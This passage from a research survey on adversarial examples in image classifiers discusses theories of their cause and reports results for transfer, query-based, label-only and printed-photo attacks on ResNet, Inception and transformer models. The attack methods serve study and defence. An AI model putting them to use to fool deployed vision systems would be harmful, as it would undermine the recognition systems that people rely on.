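Researchers also disagree about how alien the patterns are. *Not Bugs, They Are Features* can give the impression of a hidden code in the pixels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features may respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features should be called features at all. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image content, a network should be able to learn good general representations from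 them alone, which is a harder test than predicting the labels of one dataset.

In a more recent experiment, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, altered a photograph of one class until the network's last internal layer responded almost as it did to a photograph of another class. For standard ImageNet networks, the altered image still looked almost exactly like the original. For adversarially trained networks, recognisable pieces of the other photograph appeared, such as the fins of a fish. An attacker can therefore make a standard network's internal response to one image almost match its response to another, not just change the label, without a person noticing.

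The same study complicates one part of the features account. If non-robust features belong to the data, different networks should learn similar ones, and when an image is altered for one network, another should respond to it in much the same way. But pairs of standard networks agreed on these altered images less often than pairs of robust networks did. Ilyas and colleagues, however, found evidence that networks do learn similar features. They made a relabelled set with a standard ResNet-50, and the architectures that learned best from it were also the ones most often fooled by that network's adversarial examples. Both results can hold if networks share some fragile patterns but not others.

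### Limits from geometry

In another group of explanations, adversarial examples are close to unavoidable because the input space has so many dimensions. The clearest version is a theorem that Ford and colleagues apply to noisy images. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy versions of a photograph wrong, then at least half of all the noisy versions lie within 2.33σ of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65σ, whatever the shape of the error region. The errors are farthest away when the region's boundary is flat. For comparison, two noisy versions of the same photograph are typically about 550σ apart on ResNet-50's input.

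That theorem assumes nothing about the network, but it covers only the noisy images, not the clean photograph they came from. A similar theorem about photographs themselves must assume something about how photographs are distributed. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi et al., 2019) makes such assumptions. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe them, the images must be spread over the whole space of possible pixel values without being concentrated anywhere.

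Photographs don't fit these assumptions, which leave out the structure that makes a photograph recognisable. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, while nearly every random combination of pixel values looks like static. Higher resolution makes neighbouring pixels even more alike, so photographs become more concentrated as the number of dimensions grows.

A simpler argument also suggests that adversarial examples are not inevitable. Perturbation budgets rest on the assumption that no permitted change alters an image's true class. If that holds, a classifier that always gave the true class would have no adversarial examples within the budget, and people come fairly close to this. Sensitivity also depends partly on training, since an adversarially trained ImageNet network kept far more accuracy at ε = 4 than a standard Inception-v3 did. Ford and colleagues suggest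 that hard geometric limits may exist but that current classifiers are nowhere near them.

Sutton and colleagues use geometry for a more modest purpose, to show that a classifier can be highly accurate even when most points lie close to its boundary. In their model, each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the two centres are 2ε apart. With ε = 0.05, the balls overlap almost completely in two or three dimensions, so no classifier could reliably tell the classes apart. In 10,000 dimensions, a flat boundary halfway between the centres misclassifies fewer than two points in a million, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. For the same reason, all but about two points in a million lie within 0.1 of the boundary. Unlike Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' account, this one does not involve large gradients.

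But in this model the classes are close together, so even the best possible classifier is vulnerable. By contrast, an adversarially altered photograph of a dog still plainly shows a dog. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied this difference using an artificial image task with a known true boundary between the classes and practically unlimited training data. The network's ordinary mistakes lay near the true boundary, on images that people would find hard too, but adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere, often on images that were easy to classify.

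They then restricted the attack to images that the task could produce. Adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary. So most of the original adversarial examples had been of a kind absent from the training data, and training had not corrected the network's answers on them. Training with Gaussian noise, which adds some images of this kind, had a similar effect. The 90% reduction may not carry over to ImageNet, because photographs are far more varied than the images in an artificial task and nobody can say exactly which images count as possible photographs.

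### Features that share neurons

A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. This is possible if each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of all the neurons' activities, and the directions can overlap slightly. The overlaps do little harm as long as only a few features are active at a time.

An attacker can make many small overlaps between features add up. Suppose a later layer detects "fur" by measuring activity along one direction, where real fur gives a reading of 1, and 400 unrelated features each overlap with that direction by 0.1, some positively and some negatively. If the attacker shifts each feature by 0.05, always with the sign that raises the fur reading, the total is 400 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2, twice the reading for real fur. With random signs, the total would typically be about 0.1 in size. The small changes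 add up in the same way as in the linear score, but here they are changes to features inside the network rather than to pixels.

The mislabelled-image experiment limits how much interference alone can explain. If adversarial changes exploited only one network's accidental overlaps, a second network trained on the changed images should learn nothing about real photographs, but it learned a lot. Interference could still cause the bugs that don't generalise. It could also account for more of the vulnerability if overlaps follow patterns in the data, for example if networks tend to store related features in overlapping directions.

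### What each explanation implies for ordinary training

The linear and noise explanations are compatible, since both measure the distance to a roughly flat boundary. Neither explains why training puts the boundary there. The features explanation is that training does so because fragile patterns improve accuracy. Superposition, if it matters in networks of this size, would describe how those patterns interfere inside the network. Only the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable conflicts with the rest, because it leaves no role for training.

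| Explanation | Why ordinary training leaves a network vulnerable | What should reduce the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes add up | The loss on clean images doesn't penalise large gradients | Penalising the gradient during training |
| Errors under noise | The network never practises on noisy images | Fewer errors in noise |
| Non-robust features | Any predictive pattern lowers the loss, however fragile | Making fragile patterns useless in training |
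| Geometry | Even a small share of errors lies close to most images | Nearly eliminating errors |
| Superposition | Packing in extra features lowers the loss | Less overlap between features |

The success of adversarial training is consistent with several of the proposed explanations, which is partly why it doesn't show which one is right. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, for small perturbation budgets, training on single-step adversarial examples is approximately the same as penalising the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to stop a network from relying on fragile features.

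Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that if ordinary training continued after the loss had reached its minimum, accuracy on test images could still creep up, but robustness fell sharply. The features account could explain this if the last few points of accuracy come from the most fragile patterns. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead point to the gradients. As training went on, these shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and the gap widened with √d. The researchers suspect that away from the images it has trained on, a network drifts back towards the large gradients it had when its weights were random.

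## Can an attacker succeed without the weights, or through a camera?

Almost all the attacks described so far need the network's weights and control over every pixel value it receives. An attacker can often succeed without one of these. Adversarial examples made on one network may fool another, an attacker can query a network repeatedly instead of using its weights, and some adversarial examples still work after being printed and photographed.

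Attacks that don't need the weights matter when a company has retrained the network or hides which checkpoint it uses. Otherwise the attacker can download the same weights.

### Transfer between two copies of Inception-v3

If different networks rely on some of the same fragile patterns, an image that fools one should often fool another. An attacker can then run a gradient attack on a source model whose weights they have and send the resulting images to the target.

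In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether an attack can succeed without the target's weights. They separately trained two Inception-v3 networks, A and B, with different starting weights and a different order of training images. They then used A to alter 1,000 random test images with ε = 16. The transfer rate is the share of images that the target also got wrong, among those that A classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The last column gives B's errors on all 1,000 altered images.

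| Attack on A | Transfer rate to B | Transfer rate to Inception-v4 | B's error rate on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Basic iterative | 46% | 33% | 51% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 13% | 9% | 32% |

The iterative least-likely-class attack is the strongest on its source network, fooling it on more than 99% of images, but it transferred worst. Under this attack, B's error rate was 32%, only about 10 points above that of a standard Inception-v3 with no attack. FGSM has a higher transfer rate than the basic iterative attack but fools A on fewer images, so over all 1,000 images the two attacks fool B almost equally often.

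Raising the perturbation limit ε also improves transfer, even when the source model is already fooled. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the source model grew by less than 1%, but the number that transferred grew by more than 20%. An attacker without the weights therefore has a reason to use a larger, more visible change than is needed to fool the source model.

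### Why the strongest attack transferred worst

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's weights, but they did not test this. Dong and colleagues developed the idea by comparing crafting an adversarial image to training a model, with transfer to other networks as the measure of generalisation. Different networks have similar but not identical decision boundaries, so extra steps can move the image into a small region that only the source network misclassifies. When images were crafted on Inception-v3, the iterative attack's success against other networks gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten.

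Overfitting may not be the only reason. FGSM usually changes the image more, as measured by the L2 norm, because iterative attacks don't always use the full ε. The least-likely-class attack also targets one class very unlike the true one, and the change needed to reach that class may depend more on the source model's weights than the change needed to leave the true class. The 2016 experiment can't separate these effects.

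Better evidence for overfitting comes from attacking several networks at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152, attacked the combination, and tested the resulting images on Inception-v3. The plain iterative attack succeeded on 72.1% of images and FGSM on 45.7%, reversing their order from when the attacks used a single network.

### Momentum and varied inputs

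Dong and colleagues' main remedy was momentum, which makes each step depend on all the gradients so far:

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇ₓJ(xₙ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁)

Here g is the running total, which starts at zero, and μ controls how much of the old total remains. Dividing by the L1 norm stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating. Transfer was best at around μ = 1, where g is the sum of all the normalized gradients.

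Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, −1, 3 and −1 over four steps. The plain iterative attack moves the value up, down, up and down, so the value ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 5 and 4, so the momentum attack moves the value up four times.

The table gives success rates with Inception-v3 as the source, ε = 16 and ten steps for the two iterative attacks.

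| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterative | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Iterative with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Adding momentum to the iterative attack more than doubled its transfer success rate without lowering its success rate on the source model. Dong and colleagues measured steadier step directions with momentum, which they think help the attack escape those small pockets. They also note that steadier steps produce a larger L2 change, so some of the gain may come from the larger perturbation.

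Combining momentum with the three-network source raised the success rate against Inception-v3 to 87.9%. Keeping the model's weights private would therefore have given little protection at this perturbation budget.

To reduce overfitting, Xie and colleagues designed an attack that varies the input. At each step, with probability p, it resizes the image to a random size and pads it with zeros before computing the gradient. This favours changes that work on many versions of the image over those that work only at one exact pixel alignment. Transfer improves most at p = 1, but success on the source model tends to fall because the attack never computes a gradient on the unaltered image. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that the benefit breaks down when the source model is robust, mostly because of the resizing.

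### Transfer rates in 2026

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. Its untargeted tests used 1,000 images and ε = 16, usually with ResNet-50 as the source model.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
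| Iterative | 99.6% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum with varied inputs | 98.7% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

MEF looks for flat regions, where the loss stays high throughout a neighbourhood of the image. OPS combines image transformations with random perturbations when it computes the gradient. These gains can require a lot of computation, since many recent attacks compute gradients on numerous copies of the image at every step. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use in future papers.

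The old trade-off between success on the source model and transfer to other models has largely disappeared for untargeted attacks, but it persists for some targeted ones. The targeted attack SU reached its chosen class on 100.0% of images on ResNet-50 but only 2.8% on Inception-v3. The best targeted result on Inception-v3 in the same group was 79.4%, from L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine.

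These percentages can vary between studies of the same attack. Wang and colleagues report that P2FA, which alters a network's internal features, transferred from ResNet-50 to Swin on 83.2% of images and to ViT on 43.7%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports 33.4% on Swin-B and 16.2% on ViT-B for the same attack, source architecture and budget. That study used 500 images that every model classified correctly before the attack, while Wang and colleagues' formula counts every wrong label after it. Differences in checkpoints and model sizes may explain much of the remaining gap.

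*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that every attack it tested transferred much worse from Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16 than from ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3.

Researchers keep using Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 as source models mostly because earlier researchers did, and a new attack is easier to compare with old ones on the same source. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) includes Inception-v3 among its sources and cites earlier work for the choice, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* describes a single standard ResNet-50 as the common setting. The usual test images, which come from a 2017 competition, also match Inception-v3's input size of 299×299 pixels, so Wang and colleagues had to shrink them for their tests.

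An attacker has no reason to follow this convention. They can combine several public networks or train a substitute to imitate the target. *Contract And Conquer* (2026), for example, trains a ResNet-18 on the outputs of a ResNet-50. The transfer results give a company that retrains a public architecture on its own data good reason not to rely on secret weights. The success rate against that company's system may differ from the published rates, because its classes, training images and preprocessing may be different. A low transfer rate also doesn't show that a network is robust, since a better source network or attack may raise it.

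### Estimating the gradient from scores

Instead of finding a substitute, an attacker can query the target itself. If it returns class probabilities, the attacker can calculate the loss and estimate its slope at pixel value i by nudging that value up and down:

gᵢ ≈ [J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where h is a small number and eᵢ means "change value i only". On the four-input cat-and-dog classifier, raising x₃ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02 and lowering it does the reverse, which reveals the weight of 2 without any access to the weights.

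Estimating the full gradient takes two queries per input value, or 301,056 queries for ResNet-50 and 536,406 for Inception-v3, and a ten-step attack needs ten estimates. Practical attacks use fewer queries by measuring only some of the values or by changing many at once. AutoAttack limits Square Attack, which doesn't estimate a gradient, to 5,000 queries per image.

### Walking along the boundary with labels alone

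Many services return only a label, and a tiny nudge to one pixel value almost never changes it. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues gets around this by starting with an image that the network already gets wrong and moving it towards the original photograph:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values, and try again until the network gives it a label other than the original's.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original the same.
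3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise discard it, and repeat from step 2.

The image thus moves randomly along the decision boundary, getting closer to the original whenever possible. The attack adjusts its step sizes. Where the boundary is flat, about half of the sideways steps should land on the wrong-label side. If far fewer do, the boundary must curve within the length of a step, so the attack takes shorter steps. It stops when the steps towards the original are almost zero. A targeted attack starts from a real photograph of the chosen class.

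On the same 250 ImageNet images used for the gradient attacks in the earlier comparison, the attack's median squared change per value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ for ResNet-50 and 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ for Inception-v3. These equal root-mean-square changes of about 0.08 and 0.07 of a grey level. Although the attack used only the predicted labels, its median change on both networks was slightly larger than DeepFool's and smaller than Carlini–Wagner's.

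Without the weights, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, while DeepFool needed 44 passes through the network. At 100 queries a second, 1.2 million would take more than three hours. An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, a person would clearly see a cat and no trace of the Dalmatian the attack started from, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

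Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities, using only the top name each returned. They found adversarial images for both, but these models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few of the changes were as small as those on ImageNet, but most had a mean squared size between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² (a root mean square of about 8 to 25 grey levels), and some left slightly visible noise.

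Hiding the weights and the scores therefore doesn't prevent an attack. Limiting queries can make this attack impractical, but it doesn't stop an attacker if the service runs an unmodified public checkpoint, because they can run a gradient attack on their own copy and submit only the finished image.

### Printing and photographing the image

An attacker whose images reach the classifier through a camera can't control individual pixel values. In "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World", Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made for a pre-trained Inception-v3 would still fool it after being printed and photographed. They printed pairs of clean and adversarial images on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the pages with a Nexus 5X phone. Software used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and extract the images, which the same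 network then classified. The team held the camera roughly straight in normal indoor light but deliberately did not control the exact angle, distance or lighting.

They measured the damage to the attack with the destruction rate:

destruction rate = (adversarial images that the network classifies correctly after the photo) / (all adversarial images)

Both counts include only images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack. A destruction rate of 0% means that every adversarial image still fools the network after being photographed.

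Each test used 102 images. In one set of tests, the team chose the images at random. In the other, they chose images where the attack had already succeeded and the network was at least 80% confident in its wrong answer. The second set represents an attacker who can choose which picture to show. The table gives destruction rates for the top-1 label.

| Attack | Images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
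|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | selected | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative | selected | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely class | random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Iterative least-likely class | selected | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

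FGSM images survived printing and photography best and least-likely-class images worst, the same ranking as for transfer. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to iterative attacks making subtler changes, which printing and photography destroy more easily. At ε = 16, the network correctly classified 36.4% of the photographed FGSM images, compared with 79.8% of the photographed clean ones. For the least-likely-class attack at ε = 4, the figures were 75.8% and 76.8%, so photographing the images removed nearly all of the attack's effect.

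Selecting confident successes helped FGSM but hurt the iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that iterative attacks often reach very high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel changes that photographing the image destroys. The samples are small, which may explain uneven results such as the least-likely-class attack's lower rate at ε = 2 than at ε = 4 on random images. However, the gap between that attack and FGSM is far too large to be due to chance.

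To see which part of the process stops adversarial examples from working, the team applied simpler changes to 1,000 digital images at ε = 16. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of FGSM and basic iterative examples and fewer than 20% of least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative attacks.

Placing a camera in front of a public checkpoint is therefore not a defence. The team did not adapt their images for printing, so an attack designed for the camera should succeed more often. But the experiment covers only flat prints photographed from roughly straight ahead, where the attacker controls the whole picture. It doesn't give a success rate for a solid object seen from changing angles, or for a system that combines many video frames.

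Kurakin and colleagues tested a case where the attacker doesn't know the weights. They showed several of their printed images to a TensorFlow demonstration app on a phone, which used a different model from the one used to make the adversarial images. The app recognised a clean print of a washing machine but mislabelled the adversarial versions. They reported no success rate, so the demonstration shows that transfer through a camera is possible but not how often it works.

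## Are newer standard classifiers less vulnerable?

Better ordinary training has made ImageNet classifiers harder to fool with changes of half a grey level or less. The gain almost disappears in the models tested at one full grey level, and allowing larger changes can only make them easier to fool.

### Accuracy against robustness in 18 models

In an influential early comparison, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that progress in accuracy had made classifiers more fragile. They tested 18 ImageNet models from seven families, including AlexNet, VGG (plain stacks of small convolutions), Inception and ResNet. They drew 1,000 random validation images, excluded those that each model misclassified, and searched for the smallest change to each remaining image that fooled the model. For L∞ they used the iterative attack with a binary search over ε, and for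 L2 the Carlini–Wagner attack. Both attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so the models could be compared only by the size of the change needed to fool them.

The more accurate models needed smaller changes, roughly according to

smallest change = a + b · log(classification error)

where the classification error is 1 minus top-1 accuracy, and a and b are fitted constants. Because of the logarithm, every halving of the error costs the same amount of robustness, whether from 40% to 20% or from 20% to 10%. For L∞, that amount was about 0.02 on the 0–1 scale, or 5 grey levels. (This is far more than the fractions of a grey level in earlier sections, probably because the attack aimed at a randomly chosen class.)

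The formula fails by the second halving of AlexNet's error. It subtracts 0.02 for each halving, which Su and colleagues put at roughly 60% of the change needed to fool AlexNet, so AlexNet's figure is about 0.033. One halving lowers that to 0.013, and a second would make it negative, an impossible size for a change.

The fit also uses only six of the 18 models, chosen because no other model beat them on both accuracy and robustness, so it describes the best trade-off available in 2018. The six differ in architecture and depth as well as accuracy, so accuracy may not explain why the later ones are fragile.

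Models from the same family had similar robustness, and Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, the deeper models were slightly more robust under L∞. The results were consistent on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly, so harder images in their test sets can't be the only reason accurate models looked fragile.

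Models in the same family also share adversarial examples. Images that the iterative attack made on one ResNet fooled ResNets of other depths almost every time but transferred much less well to other architectures. The exception was VGG, whose adversarial examples transferred well to all the other models. An attacker could use these differences in transfer to work out which family an unknown model belongs to.

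### One architecture, 48 ways to train it

Later results conflict with the 2018 trend. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that larger models, and models pre-trained on larger datasets, tend to be more robust. Such models are usually also more accurate.

For a cleaner test, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their training. They attacked each model with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.5, a small budget chosen because standard models are so easy to fool. The table shows results for a selection of the models.

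| ResNet-50 training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.2% | 18.4% |
| Torchvision V2 | 80.3% | 39.9% |
| timm A1 | 80.1% | 27.7% |
| timm A1H | 80.1% | 36.1% |
| timm A3 | 77.6% | 23.3% |
| NoisyMix | 77.1% | 50.7% |
| DINO (no labels) | 75.3% | 13.3% |
| MoCo v3 (no labels) | 74.6% | 27.8% |

Judging by its clean accuracy, the original-recipe model appears to be torchvision's V1. All ten newer recipes from torchvision and timm, another library of PyTorch models, raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, the opposite of the 2018 trend. But clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much accuracy under attack improves. For example, A1 and A1H are equally accurate on clean images but differ by more than eight points under attack.

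NoisyMix, which mixes images and adds noise during training, did better than V2 despite lower accuracy on clean images. This fits the argument that a classifier that makes fewer errors on noisy images should have fewer adversarial examples close to the original images.

V2's lead over V1 may be smaller than it looks, because the attack's step size was 2 grey levels, four times the budget of 0.5. Every step moves a pixel value past the limit, and clipping then sets it to exactly 0.5 above or below its original value. The attack therefore repeats full-size FGSM steps and never produces smaller changes. Using smaller steps might fool V2 on many more images.

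Gavrikov and Keuper tested no budget larger than ε = 0.5, so their study doesn't show how V2 performs at ε = 4. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained at ε = 4 scored 61.2% in their test, well above any model trained with a standard recipe.

### Transformers under the same attacks

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) ran the same attacks on ResNet-50 and vision transformers (ViTs). Their main subject is self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images, for example by learning to give similar outputs for two crops of the same photograph. A small classifier trained with labels then uses the network's features to assign each image to one of the 1,000 classes.

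The budgets are listed as 0.25 and 1, without a unit. They must be grey levels, since a budget of 1 on the 0–1 scale would let the attacker replace the whole picture. The table gives accuracy, and PGD was run for 40 steps. ViT-B has about four times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.25 | FGSM, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 76.1% | 35.4% | 12.2% | 0.3% |
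| ResNet-50 | DINO | 75.3% | 25.9% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B | DINO | 78.0% | 57.9% | 22.2% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 42.6% | 15.5% | 0.8% |
| ViT-B | MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 45.1% | 13.2% | 1.1% |

Under PGD with perturbations of a quarter of a grey level, ViT-B trained with DINO is more than twice as accurate as ResNet-50, and a smaller transformer of about ResNet-50's size reaches 51.0%. With MoCo v3 training, ViT-B is only 2.5 points ahead of ResNet-50, and the smaller transformer is 9 points behind. So transformers aren't more robust in general, and their advantage depends on the training method.

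When each pixel can change by at most one grey level, the best network in the table classifies 8.4% of images correctly and the others about 1% or less. Robust accuracy at ε = 4 can't be higher than these figures. The networks differ by more than 30 points at ε = 0.25, but this gap almost disappears at budgets smaller than those researchers usually use to test defences.

The transformers in this comparison all learned without labels. In L1 tests by Shirian and colleagues, ViT-B/16, a transformer trained with labels, was moderately harder to fool than ResNet-50, though their searches on ViT-B/16 were incomplete.

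The ranking can also depend on the attack. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* found that, among models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, ResNets were more robust than transformers under FGSM but less robust under PGD.

Çağatan and colleagues did not test ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of a transformer's architecture from that of a more modern design.

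### Gains that disappear under a stronger attack

MAE, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of images and then gets some further training with labels, shows the largest gap between a weak and a strong attack. At ε = 1, Çağatan and colleagues measured its accuracy as 41.6% under FGSM and 1.9% under PGD. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 12.2% under FGSM, so testing with FGSM alone would make MAE look more than three times as robust.

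Longer training produces the same kind of gain. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v3 for 100, 300 and 1,000 passes over the data.

| Passes | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.25 | FGSM, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68.9% | 38.1% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| 300 | 72.8% | 42.1% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 74.6% | 42.6% | 15.5% | 0.8% |

At ε = 1, accuracy under FGSM nearly doubles, but accuracy under PGD stays below 2%. The apparent decline in the last column means little, because a 20-step version of the attack gave 0.5%, 0.1% and 1.1%. At ε = 0.25, accuracy rises slightly even under PGD, though by slightly less than clean accuracy does. SwAV, another self-supervised method, showed the same pattern at ε = 1. Between 100 and 800 passes, its accuracy rose from 4.0% to 6.4% under FGSM but fell from 0.3% to 0.1% under PGD.

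Label smoothing can have a similar effect, for a reason that follows from the cross-entropy gradient. Write ∇Zᵢ for the gradient of class i's logit. The gradient of the loss is then

−(1 − p_y) · ∇Z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇Zᵢ

where the sum covers the wrong classes. Suppose a network has learned its smoothed targets perfectly, so that it gives the true class about 90% and each of the other 999 classes about 0.01%. An FGSM step then pushes the true class down with a weight of 0.1 and pulls each wrong class up with a weight of 0.0001. The class closest to overtaking the true one counts no more than any other, so the step is poorly aimed.

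An iterative attack starts in the same poor direction but can correct it. Once the probability of the closest wrong class has risen to, say, 5%, its weight is 500 times what it was, and later steps move toward that class. The network's decisions are no harder to change, but finding the change takes more than one step.

Mixup trains a network on blends of two photographs, with the labels blended in the same proportions:

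x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. This encourages the outputs to change gradually on the way from one photograph to another, which may flatten the loss near each photograph and so mislead a single step. But an attacker doesn't have to move towards another photograph, and mixup includes no examples of the worst directions.

These explanations describe how such gains can arise, but they don't measure the effect of each ingredient. PyTorch's V2 recipe introduced label smoothing, mixup and longer training along with several other changes, and Gavrikov and Keuper tested only the finished weights. V2's 39.9% therefore doesn't show which ingredient helped or whether any did harm.

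Training can also make success rates misleading for attacks that require a confident mistake. The smoothed targets above correspond to a logit gap of log(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1. An attack that requires a margin of κ = 40 may fail on a network with such small gaps even if the network's label is easy to change. Su and colleagues saw this with a small MobileNet, a network designed for phones. The attack almost never succeeded at κ = 40, although the model was one of the most vulnerable of the 18 when measured by the size of the change needed to fool it. They advise against using success rates at a large κ to compare models.

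### Learning without labels

Çağatan and colleagues mainly compare seven self-supervised ResNet-50 models (Barlow Twins, BYOL, DINO, MoCo v3, SimCLR, SwAV and VICReg) with an ordinary ResNet-50 from PyTorch. On ImageNet, they used 18 attacks that compute a separate change for each image and 16 universal attacks that add the same pattern to every image. They also tested the models on other classification datasets, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and object detection.

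The table shows each model's average drop in score under attack, as a share of its original score. The networks' weights stayed fixed, and only the added parts learned the new task. The attacks differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | ResNet-50 trained with labels | Seven self-supervised models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55% | 46% to 57% |
| Other classification datasets | 60% | 51% to 60% |
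| Segmentation (Pascal VOC) | 78% | 73% to 76% |
| Detection (INRIA Person) | 79% | 75% to 85% |

Çağatan and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that self-supervised models are consistently more robust on ImageNet. Under the attacks made for each image, DINO, SwAV and SimCLR lost 64%, 63% and 61% of their accuracy, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 59%. Versions of the same three methods also did worse in Gavrikov and Keuper's test at ε = 0.5, scoring 13% to 15% compared with 18.4% for the original recipe. MoCo v3 did better than the ordinary model in both studies.

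The self-supervised models have a clearer advantage against universal patterns. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 50% of its accuracy to them, while MoCo v3 lost 36%. SwAV was the only self-supervised method that did no better than the ordinary model.

These averages overstate robust accuracy because they give equal weight to attacks that hardly work, whereas an attacker can choose the most effective one. Changing a single pixel, for example, left the ordinary ResNet-50 at 73.3% accuracy. Including such weak attacks gives a network with 0.3% accuracy under PGD at ε = 1 an average of 34.5%.

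### Fine-tuning for another task

Many users of a pre-trained ResNet-50 need classes other than the 1,000 in ImageNet. They either keep its weights fixed and train a new final layer, or fine-tune it by continuing to train all the weights on their own images.

Çağatan and colleagues compared fixed weights with fine-tuning under FGSM at ε = 0.25. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 42.8% with fixed weights and from 96.2% to 62.3% after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, its accuracy under attack was 24.5% with fixed weights and 59.3% after fine-tuning.

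Fine-tuning also changed the models' robustness ranking. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust of the eight models when their weights were fixed and the least robust after fine-tuning, while SwAV went from last place, with 19.4%, to first, with 79.9%. Across the datasets, a model's losses on ImageNet barely predicted its losses to per-image attacks after fine-tuning (a rank correlation of 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order). For universal patterns, the correlation was still 0.88.

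FGSM at a quarter of a grey level is a very weak attack, though, and the researchers warn that iterative attacks might expose other weaknesses. This improvement, like others, may disappear under PGD at a larger budget.

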